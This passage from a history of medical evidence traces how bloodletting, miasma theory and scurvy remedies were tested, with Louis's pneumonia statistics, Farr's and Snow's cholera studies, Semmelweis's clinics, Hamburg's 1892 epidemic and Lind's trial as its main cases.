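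The numbers were also small. In a modern analysis of Louis's data, the patients bled early again did worse, with a p-value of 0.07. If timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a hundred. A rough calculation from the death rates suggests that bleeding early rather than late could plausibly have led to anything from 2 fewer to 40 more deaths per hundred patients. The figures do make it unlikely that early bleeding protected patients, contrary to what physicians at the time believed.

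Louis concluded that his results "establish narrow limits to the utility of this mode of treatment". He still advised physicians to bleed patients with severe inflammation of an important organ, although popular histories credit his study with discrediting the practice. He thought bleeding shortened the illness and so left less time for complications. He also preferred the lancet to leeches, but gave no figures to support this.

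A few writers have since argued that early bleeding did some good. Brabin, in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, estimated how much iron nineteenth-century patients lost and found that early bleeding and greater iron loss were associated with faster recovery, although average mortality was higher with bleeding. Bacteria need iron, so losing it could conceivably have helped, but recovery could also have looked faster because the weakest patients had died.

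### Averages and individuals

Critics of what Louis called the numerical method objected that no two patients are identical, so a physician can't learn how to treat one patient from the average of many. Their objection restated the old Galenic view of illness.

Louis replied that the objection applied to every method, since a physician who relies on experience also groups his patients with others he has seen, only less carefully. He wrote that nobody can assess each case exactly, and that "it is precisely on this account that enumeration becomes necessary". He imagined an epidemic in which physicians gave one treatment to 500 patients, chosen indiscriminately, and a different treatment to another 500. Mistakes about individuals would be the same in both groups and would cancel out, so if more people died in the first group, its treatment was worse. He added in 1837 that in some diseases,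 such as dysentery and painter's colic, the same treatment worked for almost everyone.

His reply goes slightly too far. Mistakes cancel reliably only if patients are assigned to groups by something like drawing lots, and even that can't correct for a physician who misjudges which patients have the disease. Louis came close to seeing the need for this kind of assignment when he asked for patients "taken indiscriminately", but he had not formed his own groups this way.

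The critics were right that an average can hide differences. Suppose that half of a hundred fever patients are strong and half are frail, and that bleeding helps the strong a little but harms the frail a lot:

| | 50 strong patients | 50 frail patients | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths without bleeding | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Deaths with bleeding | 3 | 17 | 20 |

Someone who looks only at the last column will conclude that nobody should be bled, and two strong patients who could have lived will die. The remedy is to count the strong and the frail separately, with a comparison group for each. A physician who says he can tell which patients need bleeding is making a claim about the first two columns. His bedside experience is a worse guide to those than to the last, because he has fewer patients of each kind to learn from.

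Louis's method was probably more influential than his findings on bleeding. Three of his students from Geneva founded a society for medical observation in 1832 and made him president for life. *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996) calls him the direct or indirect mentor of influential British and American scientists in public health and statistics. His effect on how often physicians bled patients is much harder to find. Broussais's theories had already lost support by the time Louis's book appeared, and people on both sides of later disputes about bleeding cited Louis in support of their views.

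### Edinburgh gives up the lancet

Warner (1980), in *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy*, traced the decline of bloodletting in Edinburgh. An epidemic of relapsing fever reached the city in 1817. The patients had a hard, fast pulse, a high temperature and delirium, and wine and cold water did not seem to help them. Within a few months physicians were bleeding nearly all of them. When the fever returned in 1826, physicians usually took 20 to 24 ounces at a time, until the patient fainted. One man who was a student then later remembered mornings when "the floor was running with blood". Relapsing fever generally breaks by itself within about a week, which would have made any treatment look effective.

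The next epidemic, in 1831, was typhus. Physicians began by bleeding freely, as before, but now their patients fainted within minutes, after losing two or three ounces. The physicians took this as evidence against bleeding and changed to alcohol and other supportive treatments. An attending physician at the Royal Infirmary later recalled that he had given up bleeding for fever altogether.

By the mid-1850s Edinburgh physicians rarely bled patients for pneumonia. Yet most of them still taught that bleeding was right in principle, and some went on recommending it in print after they had stopped bleeding patients themselves.

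### Had the disease changed?

William Pulteney Alison (1790–1859), the senior figure in Edinburgh medicine, explained the discrepancy in the early 1850s by arguing that inflammatory diseases had changed in type. He held that they had been "sthenic", or strong, before the 1830s and called for bleeding, but had since become "asthenic", or weak, and patients could no longer tolerate it. On this account, physicians had been right to bleed patients before the change and to stop afterwards.

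Alison's first argument was that epidemic fever had plainly changed, from relapsing fever to typhus, so pneumonia might have changed too. The argument had some merit, because the two fevers, which physicians then took for forms of a single disease, are different diseases, so something really had changed in 1831. But it doesn't follow that pneumonia had. His second argument was that he had watched inflammations become weaker over his career, and colleagues supported him with their own recollections. But by then few pneumonia patients were being bled, so they were bound to look different from the patients he remembered.

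In the third argument, Alison took homeopaths' unexpected success with pneumonia as proof that the disease had become milder. Homeopaths gave their patients extremely diluted remedies and never bled them, so these patients were about as close to an untreated comparison group as anyone in the period had. They were not an ideal group, since people who are dangerously ill may be less likely to go to a homeopath. But Alison used their survival to defend bleeding, with an explanation that left no way for the good results of unbled patients to count as evidence against the practice.

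Others thought the human body had weakened. They blamed tobacco, the potato blight, city life, tea and coffee, or railway travel. Three centuries earlier, Sylvius had defended Galen by suggesting that the human body had changed.

John Hughes Bennett (1812–1875), an Edinburgh professor who had trained in France and Germany, argued in a lecture to students in 1855 that inflammation had never changed, that bleeding had always been useless or harmful, and that deaths from pneumonia had fallen because physicians had stopped bleeding heavily. He supported this with hospital statistics that compared mortality under different treatments and seemed to show that it fell as physicians bled patients less. His own treatment was beef tea and other nourishment, with diuretics and colchicum wine.

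Bennett's figures could not rule out Alison's theory, because they compared patients from different periods. If pneumonia had become milder in between, deaths would have fallen even without a change in treatment. In the worked example, if 90 patients in a hundred had been strong in 1820 instead of 50, bleeding would have lowered the number of deaths from 11 to about 9. A later generation of physicians, with a larger share of frail patients, would then have been right to stop bleeding. Only a comparison of bled and unbled patients in the same hospital in the same months could have excluded this possibility, and by the 1850s hardly any of Bennett's colleagues would have bled patients to make one.

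Bennett relied on theory as much as on statistics. He thought that inflammation was a leak of fluid from the blood, and that the body had to turn this fluid into cells before clearing it away. Bleeding, in his view, deprived this process of nourishment. Cells don't form out of fluid in that way, so Bennett, like van Helmont, reached a sound conclusion about bloodletting with the help of a false theory.

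Warner thinks the change-of-type theory was popular mostly because of doctors' anxieties. Most of the leading doctors had bled patients heavily when they were young, and so had the teachers they revered. If Bennett was right, one physician complained, those teachers had been "themselves deceived, or themselves deceivers". Bennett had qualified in 1837 and had no such past to defend. Carter (2010), in *Change of type as an explanation for the decline of therapeutic bloodletting*, argues that historians have sided with Bennett too readily and that Alison "may actually have been right". Alison's theory was coherent, and nobody tested it properly. But it relied on memory to show that a common disease had changed its nature at about the time when doctors changed their treatment. Ordinary regret about the past explains the same recollections more simply.

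### Numbers or ideas

The philosopher Joseph Agassi wrote in 1969 that physicians abandoned bloodletting only after "the claim that it is beneficial was tested and refuted". K. Codell Carter quotes this in *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine*, but argues that physicians gave up the practice within a generation although they had little evidence against it. In his account, bloodletting declined as part of a wider change in how people thought about disease and its causes, and in what they expected of medicine.

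Carter's examples show how well bleeding fitted the older conception of disease. In 1824 a French sergeant was stabbed through the chest in a duel and lost consciousness from loss of blood. Over the next twenty-four hours his doctors took another 90 ounces, more than half of what a healthy man has, presumably to prevent fever. He survived, and the chief physician credited the bleeding. These doctors saw inflammation as the danger. They understood it as excess heat, and they thought removing blood removed heat. An English medical encyclopaedia of the period recommended this cooling treatment for about two-thirds of the diseases in its index, including acne, diabetes, tetanus and difficult teething. Using one remedy for so many diseases makes sense if they all involve inflammation, but much less sense if each has its own cause, as germ theory later taught.

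The chronology favours Carter over Agassi. In Edinburgh, bleeding became rare before Bennett published his statistics and two decades before the controversy. An Edinburgh physician observed in 1857 that "the revolution in practice has been a silent one", and that people were only then asking why it had happened. More than forty physicians went on to argue about it for some twenty years, but bleeding was already out of use. The best-known count, by Louis, does not support Agassi either, since Louis had no unbled patients and advised bleeding in severe cases. Drakman (2024), in *The open body closed*, drew on more than 8,000 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors and other medical writings, and found that nineteenth-century bleeding did not aim to restore a quantitative balance of humours, so disproving the theory of humours would not have ended the practice.

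The order of events in Edinburgh also counts against Carter. If a new idea of disease had ended bleeding, physicians should have changed their theory before their practice. The Edinburgh physicians instead stopped bleeding because typhus patients fainted, and then looked for a theory that would excuse both their old practice and their new one. Carter's publisher says the book concludes that bloodletting "actually worked". That is plausible if it means that bleeding brought down a fever or quieted a delirious patient, but neither Louis's figures nor Hamilton's support the claim that more patients lived.

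Patient counts probably did more to prevent bloodletting from returning than to end it. While nearly all pneumonia patients were bled, there was no group to compare them with. Once physicians had stopped for other reasons, there were many unbled patients, and Bennett could show that they did not die in greater numbers. Thomas (2014) finds the mid-century challenge to bloodletting convincing and attributes the practice's survival afterward to medical conservatism.

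That survival is hard to reconcile with either explanation. William Osler recommended bleeding for pneumonia in the first edition of his textbook in 1892, when physicians had decades of mortality figures and accepted that bacteria cause disease. In 1942, a famous medical textbook still described bleeding as an appropriate treatment for pneumonia.

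## Cholera, childbed fever and the fall of miasma theory

In 1852 the best statistics on cholera in Britain supported miasma theory. William Farr (1807–1883), who compiled death records at the General Register Office, had analysed the epidemic that killed 53,293 people in England and Wales in 1849. He found that lower-lying London districts had higher death rates, and he wrote a formula that predicted a district's death rate from its elevation.

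### Farr's law of elevation

An abridged edition of his report, the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, shows how he worked. He sorted the 38 districts into terraces by their average height above the high-water mark of the Thames. On the lowest terrace, less than 20 feet up, 102 people in every 10,000 died of cholera. On the third, around 50 feet, 34 died, and on the sixth 17. Farr noticed that dividing 102 by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 gave roughly the rates on the higher terraces, and he refined this into a formula:

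C = C′ × (e′ + 12.8) / (e + 12.8)

Here C is the number of deaths per 10,000 people at an elevation of e feet, and C′ is the number at another elevation, e′. *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (Eyler, 2001) gives the predicted and observed rates.

| Elevation (feet) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths per 10,000 | 174 | 99 | 53 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 6 |
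| Observed deaths per 10,000 | 177 | 102 | 65 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 7 |

Farr chose the constant 12.8 to fit the data, but he had an interpretation for it. If people spend their days and nights on upper floors, about 13 feet above the ground, then mortality is inversely proportional to the height at which they live. He found that the law also held, though less neatly, in London's smaller sub-districts. William Duncan, the medical officer of health for Liverpool, reported that it held there too.

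Farr's theory of disease had led him to expect this law. He thought cholera came from a non-living chemical ferment, which he called "cholerine", that acted on decaying organic matter and entered the body mainly through the lungs. An astronomer at Greenwich estimated for him that about four million gallons of water evaporated from the polluted Thames in London on a summer's day. In Farr's theory, this vapour carried organic matter up with it and grew thinner as it rose. Farr also found that deaths climbed steeply after the river's night temperature passed 60°F in June, and halved in the September week when it fell to 56°F.

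Farr's theory predicted so well because the air and the water were foul in the same places. Low ground lay near the river, its wells and soil collected sewage from the terraces above, and much of it drew piped water from the dirtiest stretch of the Thames. By Farr's own figures, cholera killed 15 people in 10,000 in the districts with water from the Thames at Kew and Hammersmith, upstream of most of the sewage, and 123 in 10,000 where the water came from between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge. Warm water also suits the cholera bacterium. If infected water were the cause, deaths would have followed the same pattern by elevation and season, so the close fit was no reason to prefer foul air as the explanation.

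The two explanations could be separated only in places where height and water quality did not go together, and Farr's tables included some. Westminster had 68 deaths per 10,000 people, while the other eight of the nine lowest districts had between 97 and 205. It was the only one of the nine supplied by the Chelsea company, which filtered its water carefully. The London physician John Snow (1813–1858), who specialised in anaesthesia, collected more exceptions. Brixton, 56 feet above high water, lost 55 people per 10,000, where Farr's formula predicts about 32. Several large institutions on very low ground, including the Queen's Prison and Bethlehem Hospital, had their own deep wells and escaped cholera entirely or nearly so.

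Modern researchers have re-analysed Farr's numbers. Friendly (2021), in *Vital Statistics*, plots the districts with a separate line for each region of water supply. Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, considered eight possible explanations for the deaths in the 38 districts, and their results pointed to the importance of the water supply. Farr had the data to reach the same conclusion in 1852, but he saw sewage in the river as one more source of vapour, so the high death rates among people who drank the river water did not surprise him.

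### Two water companies

Snow had concluded in 1849 that cholera patients must have swallowed the poison, because the disease begins with pain, vomiting and diarrhoea, whereas most epidemic diseases begin with a fever. He thought the poison then multiplied in the gut and left in the patient's discharges, which reached other people on unwashed hands or in drinking water.

In south London, John Snow found a way to test his theory that contaminated water spread cholera. Two companies, the Southwark and Vauxhall and the Lambeth, had competed there for years and had laid pipes down the same streets. Neighbouring houses often had different suppliers, depending on which company an owner had once picked. In the epidemic of 1849, both companies took their water from the Thames in central London. In 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage,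 while the Southwark and Vauxhall went on pumping from Battersea.

When cholera returned, the division of customers between the two water companies created a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances rather than a researcher divide similar people into exposed and unexposed. Snow wrote in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) that some 300,000 people of every rank and trade were in two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge". Unlike a physician's choice of whom to bleed, the choice of water company in the 1830s did not depend on how likely people were to get cholera in 1854. Both groups also breathed the same air, so if vapour from the Thames caused cholera, they should have died at the same rate.

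Snow went from house to house asking where the dead had got their water. Tenants often didn't know, because their landlords paid the water rates. So he took samples home and added silver nitrate, which forms a white solid with salt. A gallon of Lambeth water gave 2.28 grains of this solid and a gallon of Southwark and Vauxhall water gave 91, so he could tell them apart at a glance. He later learned that much of the salt came from the sea and that the amount in Southwark and Vauxhall's water, drawn at Battersea, varied about twentyfold over the years. The test still worked in the dry summer of 1854, because no seawater reached Lambeth's intake at Thames Ditton.

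He began with two sub-districts in Kennington that both companies served. Of the 44 people who had died there by 12 August, 38 had lived in houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water, four in houses with Lambeth water and two in houses with only a well. If the two companies' water had been equally dangerous, Southwark and Vauxhall would have had to supply about nine in ten of the houses with piped water to account for these deaths.

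Snow and an assistant, John Joseph Whiting, then covered every district that either company supplied. The Southwark and Vauxhall supplied 40,046 houses and the Lambeth 26,107. Snow's figures for the first seven weeks also appear in the online lesson *Snow's "Grand Experiment"*. The rates below come from dividing deaths by houses. This corrects an error in his figure for the later weeks, which he printed as 573 instead of 588.

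| Period in 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall: deaths | per 10,000 houses | Lambeth: deaths | per 10,000 houses | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | 286 | 71 | 14 | 5 | 13 |
| First seven weeks | 1,263 | 315 | 98 | 38 | 8 |
| Next seven weeks | 2,353 | 588 | 302 | 116 | 5 |

Over the first seven weeks, the rest of London lost 55 people per 10,000 houses, so Lambeth's customers had fewer deaths per house than the city as a whole, although they lived among the worst-hit houses. The gap narrowed over time. Snow thought this was because the disease also spread by other means, such as soiled hands. Lambeth's customers also ate and drank away from home. The figures for the later weeks are less reliable, because local registrars collected them and could not identify the water supply in 795 cases.

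This table had a serious flaw. Snow had described houses that stood side by side, but he didn't know how many houses each company served in the streets they shared, so he had counted their customers everywhere. Some Southwark and Vauxhall customers lived in districts that the Lambeth company didn't reach, and those districts differed in elevation, wealth and housing. The physician Edmund Parkes spotted this when he reread the book for a review. Eyler notes that readers can easily miss it.

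John Simon, the Board of Health's medical officer, had better data when he reported in 1856. He counted people instead of houses, and compared the same two groups of customers in both epidemics:

| Cholera deaths per 10,000 people | 1848–49 | 1853–54 |
|---|---|---|
| Houses served by the Southwark and Vauxhall | 118 | 130 |
| Houses served by the Lambeth | 125 | 37 |

Poverty or low ground could hardly explain this, because they would have harmed Southwark and Vauxhall's customers in 1849 as well. The two groups died at nearly the same rate when both drank water contaminated with sewage, and the death rate of one group fell by 70 per cent after it stopped. Simon still concluded that foul air and foul water both caused cholera.

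### The pump handle

The Broad Street cholera outbreak began on the night of 31 August 1854 and killed more than 600 people in a small part of Soho. Snow concluded that the street's pump was spreading the disease, and at his urging the parish removed its handle on 8 September. By then new attacks had already fallen from 143 on the worst day to 12, partly because many residents had fled. Removing the handle therefore did not cause most of the decline, though in the popular story it stopped the epidemic and won Snow the argument. Snow wrote that it was "impossible to decide" whether the well still contained the poison when the handle came off.

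The pump did not convince Snow's colleagues either. A reviewer objected that wells were so common in London that any outbreak would have had one near its centre. Snow's best evidence came from a few exceptions to the local pattern. A widow in Hampstead, where there was no other cholera, had Broad Street water brought to her because she liked it. She died, as did a relative who drank it with her. Workers at a brewery near the pump, who had other things to drink, escaped. But Snow found no way for sewage to get into the well. Months later, a parish committee discovered that the cesspool of 40 Broad Street lay inches from the well's decayed lining, and that a baby in the house had probably been the first case. Her mother had rinsed the nappies over the cesspool. Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues point out in *A Rivalry of Foulness* (1998) that Snow had missed the baby because the register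 gave the cause of her death as diarrhoea.

The baby's father fell ill on the day the pump handle was removed. If the well was still leaking, removing the handle may have prevented a second outbreak.

### Why the Board of Health rejected Snow

The General Board of Health investigated the same epidemic with far greater resources. Its scientific committee, which included Farr and Simon, produced a 352-page appendix with daily readings of the wind, fog and ozone. The committee concluded that air pressure, still air and a warm river had raised clouds of tainted vapour from the Thames at night. It conceded that dirty water contributed, but judged that the influences determining where cholera struck "belong less to the water than to the air". It rejected Snow's explanation of the Broad Street outbreak, writing, "we see no reason to adopt this belief."

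The committee's microscopist, Arthur Hill Hassall, found swarms of tiny curved organisms, which he called vibriones, in every drop of every sample of cholera discharge he examined. They were almost certainly the cause of the disease. He also saw a few in healthy stools, and decided that cholera merely gave them ideal conditions to multiply. Filippo Pacini saw the organisms in Florence the same year and concluded that they caused cholera, but he persuaded very few people.

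Parkes later explained why he had doubted Snow. Men had tasted and drunk cholera discharges in 1832 without falling ill, people who washed the linen of the sick did not seem to suffer more than others, and Snow's early cases were poorly documented. He also thought Snow was wrong to insist that cholera never travelled through the air. Mainstream medicine explained epidemics by several causes acting together, and explanations that named only one sounded a little like quackery.

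Historians disagree about who reasoned better. Paneth and colleagues prefer Snow because his hypothesis ruled out so many possible results. If the brewery workers had drunk from the pump and stayed well, that would have counted against it. The Board's theory of general foulness could fit almost any result, and its investigators paid little attention to clean streets with cholera or filthy ones without it. Eyler calls Snow the dogmatist, since he began with his theory nearly complete and contrary evidence did not trouble him, while Farr weighed every factor and changed his mind.

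Both descriptions fit the record, but the way each side explained awkward cases favours Snow. A critic asked why, if water mattered so much, St Olave's had 181 deaths per 10,000 and Wandsworth only 100, when the same company supplied both. Snow replied that the company's pipes reached only part of Wandsworth and that the rest used wells, a claim anyone could check. If someone breathed the foul air of a slum and stayed well, a believer in miasma could say that he had resisted it, and nobody could check that.

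### Farr changes his mind

Farr took Snow more seriously than anyone else. In 1853 he asked the water companies where they got their water. He also published cholera deaths by water supply, gave Snow unpublished addresses from the registers and ordered local registrars to continue Snow's inquiry. By 1856 he accepted that water spread cholera matter "as well as … other channels", but he still thought people mostly inhaled it as vapour from their taps and cisterns.

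The epidemic of 1866 changed Farr's view. He noticed early on that deaths were concentrated among customers of the East London Waterworks Company, and he pressed for an investigation. Officials found that the company had been illegally pumping water from a reservoir at Old Ford that it claimed not to use. Sewage from West Ham's new sewers had leaked into the reservoir. Deaths were extremely high only in the company's area, and they fell unusually fast after it altered its supply.

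Farr now wrote that the intestinal discharges of patients spread cholera. He attributed at most 5 deaths per 10,000 in London to personal contact, air and sewer vapour together, and the rest to water. Snow had died eight years earlier. Most of London's medical officers of health had been sceptical of Snow's theory when the epidemic began, but *The Lancet* credited Farr with making it "irresistible".

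Farr's idea of the poison had changed too. In the 1840s he had followed the chemist Justus Liebig, who saw disease as a kind of chemical decay. By 1866 he was citing Louis Pasteur on fermentation and Pacini on the particles in cholera discharges, and he described the poison as tiny particles that reproduced. If cholera comes from any rotting matter, vapour is a plausible carrier and sewage is one source among many, but if it comes from particles that multiply in the gut, it matters a great deal whose sewage is in the water. Still, Farr never gave up his law of elevation, and he included a modified version in his reports on both later epidemics.

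### Two maternity clinics in Vienna

Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865), a Hungarian physician at the Vienna General Hospital, had an even cleaner comparison than Snow's. The hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. Women who gave birth in the first clinic were far more likely to die of childbed fever, a bacterial infection of the womb that spreads to the blood. Patients knew this, and some begged not to be admitted there.

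The usual explanation for childbed fever was a miasma, or as the Viennese put it, "atmospheric, cosmic and telluric" influences. Semmelweis saw that these could not explain why the first of two clinics in the same building had more childbed fever than the second. Crowding could not explain it either. Women tried to avoid the first clinic, so the second was often more crowded. Women who gave birth in the street on their way to the first clinic also fell ill less often than those who gave birth inside it.

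In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Kolletschka's own autopsy report described the same changes that Semmelweis had seen in women who died of childbed fever. Students and doctors in the first clinic went straight from dissecting corpses to examining women in labour, while the midwives did no dissections. Semmelweis decided that the students and doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and in mid-May he made everyone wash in a chlorine solution until the smell of the corpse was gone. He published the mortality figures in his 1861 book.

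| | First clinic: births | Deaths | Rate | Second clinic: births | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 20,042 | 1,989 | 9.9% | 17,791 | 691 | 3.9% |
| 1847 (washing from May) | 3,490 | 176 | 5.0% | 3,306 | 32 | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 3,556 | 45 | 1.3% | 3,219 | 43 | 1.3% |

Popular accounts often overstate the evidence by quoting the fall from 57 deaths in April 1847 to 6 in June. April was an exceptionally bad month, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway, and the clinic had lost only 27 women from January to March. The figures for full years are much more convincing. The first clinic had a higher death rate than the second in every year from 1841, and the difference disappeared in the first full year of washing.

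Most of Europe's leading obstetricians were nevertheless unconvinced, partly for personal reasons. Semmelweis was asking doctors to believe that they had killed their patients, his chief opposed him, and the hospital did not renew his post in 1849. He published almost nothing himself until 1861, and then wrote open letters that called his opponents murderers.

Others had scientific reasons for doubting Semmelweis. Colleagues had announced his discovery for him, and many readers thought it meant that childbed fever came only from corpses, so any outbreak in a hospital without dissections seemed to refute it. Semmelweis had extended his theory to include infection from living patients in the autumn of 1847, after a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb apparently infected most of the women in the beds near her. In Copenhagen, Carl Levy doubted that such tiny traces of matter could kill,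 and he thought the figures covered too short a time. In Britain, James Young Simpson mistook the theory for the familiar view that the fever was contagious. Like Snow, Semmelweis was also claiming one necessary cause for a disease that his colleagues attributed to many.

Semmelweis had no mechanism that could answer Levy. He thought the harmful agent was decaying animal matter, which is closer to miasma theory than to germ theory, and that the air could sometimes carry it. Unlike dead matter, a few living bacteria can multiply into billions, but hardly anyone was thinking about wounds in this way in 1847. Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865, shortly before Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, began to publish his results with antiseptics, whose use he based on Pasteur's work.

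### Koch's bacillus and Pettenkofer's drink

Robert Koch (1843–1910), the German physician who had identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, went to Egypt and then Calcutta to look for the cause of cholera. In 1884 he reported finding a comma-shaped bacillus in the intestines of cholera victims but not in people with other bowel diseases. He had grown it in pure culture and had also found it in a water tank used by people who were falling ill. But he couldn't give the disease to animals, so he lacked the proof his own standards required. A British commission that followed him to Calcutta rejected his conclusion that the bacillus caused cholera.

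Koch's most formidable critic was Max von Pettenkofer (1818–1901), the professor of hygiene in Munich. Pettenkofer had come to accept that a germ was involved, but he thought it could cause an epidemic only among susceptible people, and only after it had ripened in suitable soil with the groundwater at the right level. On this theory, swallowing the germ by itself should be fairly harmless.

On 7 October 1892, Max von Pettenkofer, aged 73, drank a culture of Koch's cholera bacillus, after taking bicarbonate of soda so that nobody could claim his stomach acid had killed it. He had diarrhoea for several days, and his stools were full of the bacilli, but he was otherwise well. His assistant Rudolf Emmerich repeated the experiment ten days later and had a worse attack, but also recovered. Pettenkofer took the results as confirming his view that the bacillus alone could not cause cholera.

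Pettenkofer's experiment was brave, but two people were far too few to test Koch's theory. Many people who swallow the cholera bacterium have mild symptoms or none. Farr had estimated that for every 90 people in England who had cholera in 1849, about 1,100 had diarrhoea. If the same poison caused all of these cases, only about one infected person in 13 became seriously ill, and two people taken at random would both escape serious illness about 85 per cent of the time. If half of the diarrhoea was of the ordinary kind, both would still escape about 74 per cent of the time. So even if Koch was right, Pettenkofer and Emmerich were likely to avoid serious illness. Pettenkofer had also had cholera in 1854, which may have left him with some immunity, and people have suspected that the laboratory sent him a weakened culture.

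### Hamburg and Altona

Meanwhile, the neighbouring cities of Hamburg and Altona were providing a much better test than Pettenkofer's drink. Cholera broke out in Hamburg in August 1892 and killed about 8,600 people, or 13 in every thousand. Some streets had Hamburg on one side and Altona on the other, yet Altona lost only about 330 people, or two in every thousand, and some of them had probably caught the disease in Hamburg.

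Hamburg and Altona had the same climate and much the same soil. Both took their water from the Elbe, and Altona's was dirtier to begin with because its intake lay downstream of Hamburg's sewers. But Altona filtered its water slowly through beds of sand, which remove most bacteria, while Hamburg had put off building filters and supplied raw river water. Koch showed that the epidemic stopped at the boundary between the water supplies rather than at the city limits. One block of workers' housing on the Hamburg side drew its water from Altona, and nobody there caught cholera.

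Neither foul air nor Pettenkofer's ripening soil could explain a cholera boundary that ran down the middle of a street. Comparing the two sides followed the same logic as Snow's comparison, but by 1892 people could also look for the bacilli in the river. Hamburg opened its own filtration works the following year.

### Sewers built against smells

After a fire destroyed its centre in 1842, Hamburg became one of the first cities on the Continent to build a modern sewer system. The sewers made the streets cleaner, but they emptied into the Elbe, and the tide could carry the sewage back up to the water intake. Sewers protect a city from cholera only if they keep sewage out of the drinking water, and an engineer who thought the danger came from the smell had no particular reason to check whether they did.

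London had made the same mistake earlier. The reformer Edwin Chadwick told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that "all smell is, if it be intense, immediate acute disease", and London replaced its cesspools with water closets, which took the smell out of houses but drained into the river that supplied their piped water. Snow judged that by 1849 this had made the Thames at Battersea dirtier than it had been at London Bridge in 1832.

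In 1852 Parliament ordered London's water companies to stop taking household water from the tidal Thames and to filter what they supplied. In the hot summer of 1858 the river stank so badly that members of Parliament could hardly work beside it, and within weeks they voted the money for new main sewers. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette built large sewers parallel to the Thames that caught the waste before it reached the river and released it well downstream of the city. London's last cholera epidemic came in 1866, in the East End, where the new system was still incomplete.

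The sanitary reformers deserve much of the credit for defeating cholera. In Munich, Pettenkofer campaigned for sewers and clean water because of his soil theory, and deaths from typhoid, which also spreads through sewage, fell steeply. John Sutherland, the Board of Health's chief inspector in 1854, had argued that if impure water was dangerous, "the manner of its action is of very secondary importance". Paneth and colleagues quote Arthur Newsholme, a later public health official, making a similar case for the campaign against filth.

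A wrong theory gives good advice as long as the thing it blames accompanies the real cause. Miasma theory blamed foul smells, so its advice failed when infection came without them. People considered the water from the Broad Street pump, which spread cholera, some of the purest in the parish, and Snow found less visible impurity in it than in water from other pumps nearby. Millbank Prison filtered Thames water through sand and charcoal until it looked perfectly clear, but its inmates kept dying of cholera until the prison switched to a deep well in 1854.

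Miasma theory also led the authorities to waste effort spreading lime on the streets of Soho during the Broad Street outbreak to neutralise the vapours. Because they did not think cholera passed from person to person, they made no provision for isolating patients or protecting nurses. Newsholme thought that disbelief in contagion had delayed safe water. Bingham and colleagues hold that hundreds more people died in Britain because the medical elite rejected Snow's theory.

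### Counts, microscopes and a rival theory

Neither statistics nor microscopy alone overthrew miasma theory. Semmelweis's figures were very clear, and Simon's comparison of the two water companies was better than Snow's, but Simon easily fitted it into the old theory. Hassall and Pacini saw the cholera organism thirty years before Koch, but neither changed the prevailing opinion.

Eyler argues that doctors could not accept Snow's work until ideas about the causes of disease had changed greatly, and he thinks Farr's later studies helped them accept it. K. Codell Carter gives most weight to the idea that each disease has a single necessary cause, and he counts Semmelweis among its pioneers. Richard Evans treats the Hamburg epidemic of 1892 as the turning point in Germany, when Koch's bacteriology and a huge natural experiment supported each other.

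Farr's career suggests that the counts and the mechanism were probably both needed to change his mind. The figures from south London persuaded him by 1856 that water was involved, but he went on believing in vapours. Pasteur's work then gave him a picture of disease in which Snow's claim made sense, and when water from the Old Ford reservoir spread cholera through the East End, he could see what the figures meant. The same evidence had less effect on people who had no rival theory to explain it, which may be why belief in miasma survived so many good comparisons.

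Miasma theory also declined gradually. *Death and miasma in Victorian London* (Halliday, 2001) shows that some people still believed it in the twentieth century. By then most doctors had learned that foul air does not cause epidemics, and many too quickly concluded that diseases hardly ever spread through the air.

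## Corrections that were lost, delayed or carried too far

Most doctors who gave up miasma theory had never tested it. They learned that it was false from teachers and textbooks, the same way earlier doctors had learned that it was true. Corrections passed on by testimony can go wrong in the same ways as any other report. The Royal Navy, for example, adopted an effective remedy for scurvy and then lost it.

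### Lind's twelve sailors

Scurvy makes the gums swell and bleed, and eventually kills. It is caused by a lack of vitamin C, which humans can't make and which the stored food on long voyages hardly contained. Sailors found the cure several times. *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases* reports that Vasco da Gama's crew bought oranges on the African coast in April 1498 and that the sick had recovered six days later. Milne (2012), in *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?*, notes that the English captain Richard Hawkins called oranges and lemons a "certain remedy" in 1593. In 1617 John Woodall, surgeon-general of the East India Company, advised sending lemon juice with every ship.

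In May 1747 James Lind, a Scottish surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with scurvy who were as similar as he could find. He kept them in the same quarters on the same basic diet, and gave each of six treatments to two men. One pair drank about a litre of cider each per day. Another took dilute sulphuric acid, a third vinegar, a fourth sea water, and a fifth a paste of garlic, mustard seed, dried radish root and gum myrrh. The last two men each ate two oranges and a lemon a day until the fruit ran out after six days. By then one of them was fit for duty, and the other had recovered so well that Lind made him nurse to the rest.

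Twelve patients were enough because the effect was so large. If all six treatments had been useless, the chance that the two men who recovered best had received the same treatment would have been about one in eleven, and the chance that both had received the fruit would have been one in 66. The earlier reports from sailors made the result more convincing. However, Lind did not explain how he assigned the men to treatments. The men also do not appear on the ship's sick list, so some people have alleged that he made the trial up.

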